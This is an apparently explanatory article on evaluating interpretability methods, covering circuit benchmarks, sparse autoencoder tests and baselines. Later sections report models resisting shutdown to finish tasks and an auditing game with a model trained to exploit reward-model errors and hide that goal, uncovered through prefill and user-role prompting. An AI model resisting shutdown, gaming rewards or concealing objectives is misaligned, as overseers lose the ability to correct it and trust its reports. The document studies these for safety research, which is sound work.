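| Proposed circuit | 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Random sets (average) | 3.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Early heads only | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Proposed circuit, in a model with backup heads | 3.6 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 0.85 |

The early heads in the third row detect that "John" occurs twice. Without them the model cannot choose the right name, so they pass the necessity test. They fail the sufficiency test because they cannot produce an answer without the later heads that use this information.

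The last row has the opposite problem because of self-repair. The circuit can do the job alone, but backup heads take over when it stops working, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would conclude that the ten heads were irrelevant. Replacing the circuit and the backup heads together would reveal the circuit's role, if the researcher knew which heads were the backups.

A circuit can also score well just because it is large. A researcher might keep 130 of the 144 heads and get a sufficiency of 0.95. But if random sets of 130 heads reach 0.90, the explanation adds only 0.05. The random sets must therefore be the same size as the circuit.

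Measuring specificity requires testing the model on other tasks as controls. Replacing the ten heads lowers the score on the name task by 3.0. If it also lowers the scores for matching verbs to subjects and for recalling capital cities by 0.5 each, specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. Leaving out the capital cities task would raise specificity to 0.86, so a reader needs to know which control tasks the researcher chose.

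Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Tests on one circuit do not show which method of finding circuits works best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods on fixed data with fixed metrics. It has four main tasks: the name task above, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two extensively, and Mueller and colleagues added the last two because they had not been studied as much. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and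 a network that the team trained to contain a known circuit. Submitters never see the private test set, which for the name task contains names absent from the public data.

The benchmark has two tracks. In circuit localisation, a method has to find the connections in the model that matter most for a task. The score for a circuit *C* in a model *N* is a version of sufficiency that subtracts what remains when nothing works normally:

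f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* is the logit gap between the right answer and the right answer to an altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. When *f* is 1, the circuit has the same logit gap as the full model. The benchmark computes *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method cannot gain from a convenient choice of size. One metric is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

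Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients generally did best on both metrics. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, and takes several small steps to improve the estimate. On the name task, the circuits it found had a distance from the full model of 0.04 or less in all four public models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, the distance was 0.22. Some other methods came close, including one that learns which connections it can switch off without changing the behaviour.

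The leading method's area under the curve was 3.20 for Gemma on the name task, whereas a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out the parts that push toward the wrong answer. This metric therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what makes the model succeed. The distance metric is better for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

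Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect exactly, was not always the best method. Its distance on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it runs so slowly that it was given fewer examples. They also note that it tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when a researcher removes many at once, as with backup heads.

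In the other track, causal variable localisation, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's intermediate values. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis might be that the model carries the one as schoolchildren do. To test it, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and on 30 + 47, which does not, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps, called interchange interventions, that give the predicted answer.

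The table shows some results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over the model's layers.

| Features used for the swap | Letter of the right choice | Position of the right choice | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the hypothesis | 94% | 77% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 86% | 66% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 80% | 58% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 77% | 46% | 35% |

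Distributed alignment search, which trains directions in the activations to fit the hypothesised variable, did best. This is unsurprising, because it is the only method that uses the hypothesis to build its features. The weak results for SAE features are more informative, because SAEs are meant to provide better units of analysis than neurons, and here they did not. The low scores for the carry may be due more to the hypothesis than to the methods. Mueller and colleagues think that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot capture.

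*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which later entries improved some of these scores. In the circuit track, one team averaged the estimates of several methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful when the team resampled the data. Both ideas helped on some tasks, but no entry won on both metrics. In the other track, adding a non-linear step to alignment search raised the average score for locating a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 84%, but did not improve the score for locating the carry.

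Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search may find a variable that the model does not have, because the search has learned to compute it. A high score on this track is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also runs the search on something that cannot contain the variable.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

In an ordinary model nobody knows the true circuit, so both of MIB's circuit metrics measure whether a circuit reproduces behaviour. Researchers can instead train a network to implement a known algorithm and test whether a method finds it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such networks. Its training procedure, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, uses swaps like the one in the addition example to make parts of the network carry out steps of the chosen algorithm. Researchers then know which parts belong to the circuit and can count how many a method finds and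 how many it misses.

Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) works backward from the model's output and removes each connection whose replacement changes the score by less than a threshold. On these networks, it found the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which needs far fewer runs of the model because it estimates the effects of all the replacements together.

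Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on one network in MIB whose circuit is known. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. The method that led on the ordinary models got 0.71, but a cruder version that skipped the integrated gradients and used average activations got 0.78. Exact patching got 0.28, which is worse than guessing. The ranking may not hold on other networks, but it suggests that the method whose circuits best reproduce a behaviour may not be the best at finding the algorithm.

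*InterpBench* describes its networks as a worst-case test and argues that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. But a method that finds a circuit deliberately put into one of these networks may still fail on a large model whose training spread the same job over many parts. The circuits in these networks are also made of whole attention heads and similar units, so the networks cannot yet test SAEs, which work at a finer scale.

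### Controls that catch empty explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, since its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

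In a small demonstration in the paper, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the weak correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, probably because even an untrained network preserves some information about the input words.

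Researchers can run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and credit the trained model only with the difference. If chance is 50%, and a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model and 80% on the random one, training accounts for only five of the 35 percentage points above chance. Researchers can also randomise a single block to find out whether an effect depends on it, or compare the trained model with a copy saved partway through training.

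SAEs have done badly on this test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for reconstruction and for automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can describe what each feature responds to. A readable label for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept.

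Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. One control kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. The mildest control let the decoder's directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

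| Measure | Randomised SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Two of these measures, reconstruction and concept detection, come from SAEBench, a test suite for SAEs. The comparison shows that these scores cannot distinguish a dictionary of learned concepts from a largely random one. It does not prove that trained SAE features are meaningless, because each control still trained part of the SAE, and a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is about 37 degrees away from it.

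The same researchers also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. This is a problem for auditors because a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would be among the infrequent ones that the SAEs missed.

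*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats random controls as a weak test. A method can pass it and still give one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many such explanations for the same behaviour. The paper recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce a behaviour alone, as with the backup heads. When many explanations fit the same observations, as often happens with probes, it recommends restricting what kinds of explanation count, for example by limiting a probe's complexity.

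### Predicting the model without running it

The same paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that answers questions about the network. The researcher has to state which questions the surrogate should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. A much stricter version requires the explanation to predict or guarantee the network's behaviour without running the network.

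Two-digit addition shows what such a guarantee would involve. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Running the model on all of them would establish its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Suppose the explanation is that one part of the network adds the units digits and another adds the tens digits and the carry. If that is all the network does, there are only 300 cases to check: 100 pairs of units digits and 200 combinations of tens digits and carry. In general, a better explanation allows a shorter proof of the model's accuracy.

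But the network also contains parts that the explanation leaves out, and the proof has to limit how much they could affect the answer. Suppose that the right answer leads every other answer by at least 2.0 in the 300 cases. If the proof shows that the remaining parts can shift that lead by at most 0.5, the model is certain to get all 10,000 sums right. If it shows only that they can shift the lead by at most 3.0, it guarantees nothing, even if the model never makes a mistake. Gaps in the explanation therefore weaken the guarantee by a measurable amount, whereas a few persuasive examples can hide them.

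Small unexplained effects add up. If 1,000 unexplained parts can each shift the lead by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. A researcher who accepts that assumption could produce a much tighter estimate instead of a proof, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the parts worked together, as they might in a model trained to misbehave on a particular trigger.

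An estimate of this kind can be compared with sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the failures. Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations. A developer who samples 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet about ten failures would occur in ten million conversations with users. If an explanation of the model's internals gave a better estimate of the failure rate for the same amount of computation, that would be strong evidence of understanding. If it did no better, the explanation might still be true, but it would not help anyone estimate the risk.

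This standard is probably the hardest for a false explanation to pass. It is also the hardest to apply to a large model, because the unexplained parts far outnumber the explained ones and behaviours of interest, such as deception, have no simple right answer to check against.

### True explanations that help nobody

Human interpretability is the only one of the five checks that measures whether anyone benefits from an explanation, but it is also the most expensive and subjective. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, and that the opposite can also happen. A circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" does not help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, even if the circuit scores high on necessity and sufficiency.

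In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about MIB and InterpBench. They consider both valuable for improving methods, but think the controlled settings limit what the benchmarks contribute to understanding frontier models. In their planned competition, participants will therefore judge whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it, rather than recover a circuit. The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier that used its internal confidence signals was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

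## Comparing a method with simpler ones

Even a true explanation can waste a developer's effort if a simpler method does the same job. The simpler method, or baseline, may be asking the model a question, rewording the prompt or using a simple classifier. Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with baselines more thoroughly than any other interpretability method, and the results led Google DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority.

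### What the first SAE scores measured

An SAE has to balance two aims during training. The rebuilt activation should lie close to the original, and only a few features should be active at once. For an activation *x*, feature values *h* and a rebuilt activation *x̂*, the basic design minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Researchers compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. They presented most new designs as progress because these reconstructed activations better at the same L0.

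This score failed Google DeepMind's test for a good proxy because nobody knew how much a small improvement mattered. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with infinitely many features could in theory reach a perfect score with one feature active at a time. It would need a separate feature for every activation, making it a lookup table that explains nothing.

Optimizing for the score can also make an SAE worse. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and one for pigs. The word "pig" should activate both, but the SAE can use one fewer active feature if the pig feature also carries the mammal information. This improves sparsity without hurting reconstruction, but the mammal feature no longer activates on pigs, so anyone using it to detect mammals will miss them. Researchers call this feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S might be active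 on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. If a feature for dangerous behaviour had similar gaps, a monitor that relied on it would miss some of that behaviour.

### Eight measures instead of one

SAEBench therefore has eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
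| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a feature for a word's first letter fails because other features have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact and spares related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
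| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether disabling a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether disabling the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight measures. Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on the other measures. In the usual sparsity range, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested groups, led on five of the eight despite worse reconstruction. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and the descriptions of features, but made most designs worse at absorption and SCR.

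SAEBench includes several tasks on which baselines beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to keep its coverage broad. A high SAEBench score can therefore help a researcher choose between SAEs, but it is a poor guide to whether to use one at all.

Some of the measures have since turned out to be unsound. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each of six measures five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores must be noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. With so few runs, that difference has to exceed about 2.78 × *s*√2, or 3.93*s*, to be significant at the usual 95% level. This threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.086 for SCR with 500 disabled features, where the average score was 0.351.

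Chanin also scored SAEs at intervals during training. With 500 features disabled, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. When he compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds, he could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores, four of which were reconstruction scores. This may help explain why researchers relied on reconstruction for so long, since it can be measured precisely and the measures closer to real use are noisy.

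The audit also weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were among the measures they did well on. It does not strengthen the case for the reconstruction score, because noise in the other measures is not evidence that better reconstruction leads to more useful features. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. It came from a study that compared SAEs directly with ordinary probes.

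### Detecting known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on probing because people already use probing and SAEs ought to help with it. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less training data and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The researchers collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the model Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained five baseline methods on the raw activations, each with ten settings to choose from: logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions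 on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

The researchers wanted to know whether a practitioner who already has the baselines gains anything from SAE probes as well, and they called their test the "quiver of arrows". Let *B* be the set of baselines and *S* the set of SAE probes. For any set of methods, best(·) is the one with the highest score on validation data, and the practitioner's gain is

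gain = AUROC_test(best(B ∪ S)) − AUROC_test(best(B))

AUROC measures how reliably a probe ranks "yes" examples above "no" examples. The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may score highest on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected little benefit from SAE probes in this setting, so they made the tasks harder in four ways.

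- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data, although they were selected on as many as 40 tasks. The quiver test does not work when labels are wrong or texts are changed, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data. In those conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French,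 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing when the researchers tried harder to find a strong baseline. They had published a more positive post some months earlier. At first, SAE probes seemed to do better than the other methods on some very noisy datasets. But the researchers had picked the best method by its test score, and when they picked it by its validation score instead, they could no longer tell reliably which method was better.

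Suppose a baseline and ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten SAE probes will score about 0.83 on average, so it will look about 0.03 better than the baseline even though none of the ten is actually better.

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value over the whole text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use every token, by learning which ones to attend to.

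A commenter on the post argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines, because the researchers took activations from only one layer. The model may represent some concepts clearly only in other layers, and a baseline can then combine many weakly related signals, which an SAE probe with few features cannot do. Another participant agreed that the test should include several layers but doubted that this would change much. The researchers did favour the baselines by choosing the layer where the baselines performed best, but they also favoured the SAEs by using test scores to shortlist them. The negative result is therefore fairly strong evidence about probing for known concepts, at least with the SAEs available in early 2025.

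### Harmful requests and DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes to detect whether a user's request had harmful intent, including when the user added a jailbreak. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. For the final test, they used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless but harmful-looking prompts that were not in the training data.

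A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC above 0.999 on the final test. No single SAE feature fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and worked on similar data, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUROC about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test than the probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

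The team gave several possible reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may lack some of the relevant features, or its features may capture accidental patterns as readily as real ones. Better SAEs might fix the second problem, but the first would be a limit of the method.

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result was enough to justify a change of direction, and they also cited negative results by other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find compelling cases where SAEs beat baselines. They paused fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

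### Steering against a prompt

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen topic. It tested SAEs, probes and two "lens" methods, which translate an activation into words the model is likely to produce. The baselines were steering vectors and plain prompting. The ten topics were simple, such as coffee, chess and snow, and the 210 prompts were open-ended enough to allow any of them. The researchers scored how often the topic appeared and how much the quality of the text dropped. The lens methods beat SAEs and probes, but changing activations often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall. The researchers meant the test to be easy, so the result is discouraging for harder uses.

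A larger benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion the following year. It took 500 concepts for each of four test sites from the labels of existing SAE features, and used a language model to generate 144 training examples per concept. Each method had to detect the concept in new text and steer the model toward it. For steering, a language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. *AxBench* tuned each method separately, choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

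| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature picked with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
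| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

A classifier that only counted words detected the concepts about as well as the best SAE feature. It probably benefited from regularities in the generated text, but every other method in the test could have done so too. The table also shows that methods that detect concepts well don't always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods, and picking SAE features with labelled examples improved detection a lot but not steering. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores barely changed.

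Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels for SAE features are often shallow, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen tested that explanation in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. This shows that the original comparison understated how well SAEs can steer. But someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't replace it with one that the SAE has a good feature for.

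Jørgensen and Hansen also note that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. The reason for the advantage does not matter to a developer who only wants a certain behaviour. It matters more in safety work, where people may worry that the model does not follow instructions honestly, so a test with a cooperative model could overrate prompting.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

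In all these comparisons, the researcher chose the concept beforehand. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it may be most useful for finding things a researcher didn't expect.

The DeepMind team took its harmful requests from one dataset and its harmless ones from another. One of the SAE features that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, and doubts that it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The correction probably improved the linear probe's score in the final comparison, so that score partly reflects the SAE's contribution.

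Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature's predictions differed from many of the labels, and inspection showed that the feature was often right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label in 25% of cases.

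The researchers later got the same insights without an SAE. For example, they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But by then they knew what they were looking for, and reproducing a known discovery is weaker evidence for a baseline than making the discovery first. The researchers think their baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data. They also found the SAE much easier to use because labelled features were already available online.

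A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed datasets and the same amount of time, give only one group an SAE, and count the flaws each group finds. The closest existing tests are audits of models with planted secrets, where SAEs have sometimes helped.

### How to run the comparison

The researcher should list the simpler methods to compare against before seeing any results from the new one, because it is tempting to stop looking for alternatives once the new method performs better. The choice of simpler methods depends on the task.

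| Job | Simple methods to try first |
|---|---|
| Detect a concept | Asking a language model, counting words, logistic regression on activations |
| Change a behaviour | Rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning, a steering vector from average activations |
| Explain a behaviour | Reading the model's written reasoning, editing the prompt |
| Find flaws in a dataset | Reading a sample, running an ordinary probe over general text |

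Every method should then get the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of combinations of settings to try, labelled examples and hours of work. For an SAE, the settings include the layer, size, sparsity and number of features in the probe. Five options for each would give 625 combinations, compared with ten for a baseline in the probing study. An equal budget also helps keep the new method from being underrated. For example, SAEs steered much better once Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to match SAE features to concepts.

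The researcher chooses each method's settings on validation data and scores the result once, on test data that no method has seen. If real use will differ from the training data, the test data should differ too, as when DeepMind held back some jailbreaks for testing. When the validation data cannot represent the test data, the researcher has to choose the method in advance. Repeating the whole comparison with several random seeds shows whether a gain is larger than the noise. Reporting the gain from adding the new method to the old ones is also useful. A method that does worse on average may still be worth having if a practitioner can tell in advance where it will do better.

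Finally, the researcher should report what each method costs to build and run, including people's time. In AxBench, generating a training example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. These figures leave out the computation needed to train a vector for each concept, but Wu and colleagues conclude that the supervised methods are much cheaper than SAEs. Their calculation assumes that somebody can name the concepts, and AxBench took its list from SAE labels.

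### A question that needed no white-box tool

The same rule applies to explaining a model's behaviour. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which suggested a possible drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated this using only black-box methods.

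In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems and requested each new one with a command. On the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could not submit its answers. The team counted any action other than the next request as resistance, even a brief look at the files.

When the instructions did not mention shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. The team read the model's reasoning in the remaining episodes and found that it had always written that it needed to find a way to finish the task or save its progress. This suggested that the model did not know which instruction took priority.

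The team tested this idea by changing the prompt. When they told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 episodes. It stayed at 100% when they also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time with the same prompts, in 500 episodes each. All three models also complied every time in a control experiment where the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

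The edits mattered because a model's written reasoning can be misleading. The team used it only to form a hypothesis that the edited prompts could refute. The method depends on the model writing readable reasoning, and it can miss rare failures. After 1,000 episodes without resistance, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might return with more samples or in a modified test.

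Other prompts have worked less well. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests even when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over any other instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompts raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts, confirmed that they were less effective than its own, and concluded that the environment is too sensitive to wording to be good evidence of self-preservation.

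A critic objected that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, since the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. The critic added that the new prompt might only show that current models give more weight to explicit instructions, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A defender of the study answered that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to seek survival, and that the narrower explanation is enough to account for the results.

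Both sides accept that prompt wording changes the behaviour. They disagree about what a model will do without the clarifying instruction, and the experiment does not measure that. An interpretability method would add something if it could predict, before anyone ran the episodes, which prompts would fail on which model.

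## Auditing models with planted hidden behaviours

When an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into the model themselves, so they can compare the investigators' report with what they planted. The difference in success rates between audits with and without a particular tool is the tool's uplift.

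Researchers know what an audit should find only if the planting worked. They need to confirm that the model shows the behaviour outside its training examples, that it does not reveal the behaviour when asked, and that the training left no other traces that would give it away. The last condition has been the hardest to meet.

### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the auditing game that most later work builds on. Sam Marks and his colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these errors as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

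The researchers held back the other five errors to test what the model had learned. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The model also exploited errors it had never practised exploiting, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits. It may instead have been imitating the AI systems described in the documents. This did not affect grading, because reward-model errors would be the correct explanation in either case.

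At this stage the model freely admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team could not see the data. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

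Three teams gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 errors, while the team without the training data failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the full list there, or ask the model what it knew about errors in reward models.

The teams also used behavioural attacks. When an auditor began the model's answer with the first words of a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. It also rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Another technique makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The training against confession covered only the assistant's role, so the model concealed less when writing as the user, and in one transcript it eventually asked a question directly about its own behaviour.

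### What the SAEs contributed

In the best-performing team, one researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One feature responded to training documents about reward-model errors.

This result doesn't show that the SAE revealed anything about the model, although at first it looked as if the team had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. Anthropic then found the documents just as well with semantic search, a baseline that ranks the training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The query was the same sentence, which, like the documents, is about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

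A second comparison favoured the SAE. In this case, the auditor has only the odd omelette recipe and wants to know why it contains chocolate. Searching the data for similar text returns other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe concern reward-model errors, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. An auditor could therefore use the SAE to trace a strange behaviour to the documents behind it, which the search could not do.

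Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of four teams and says the work does not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

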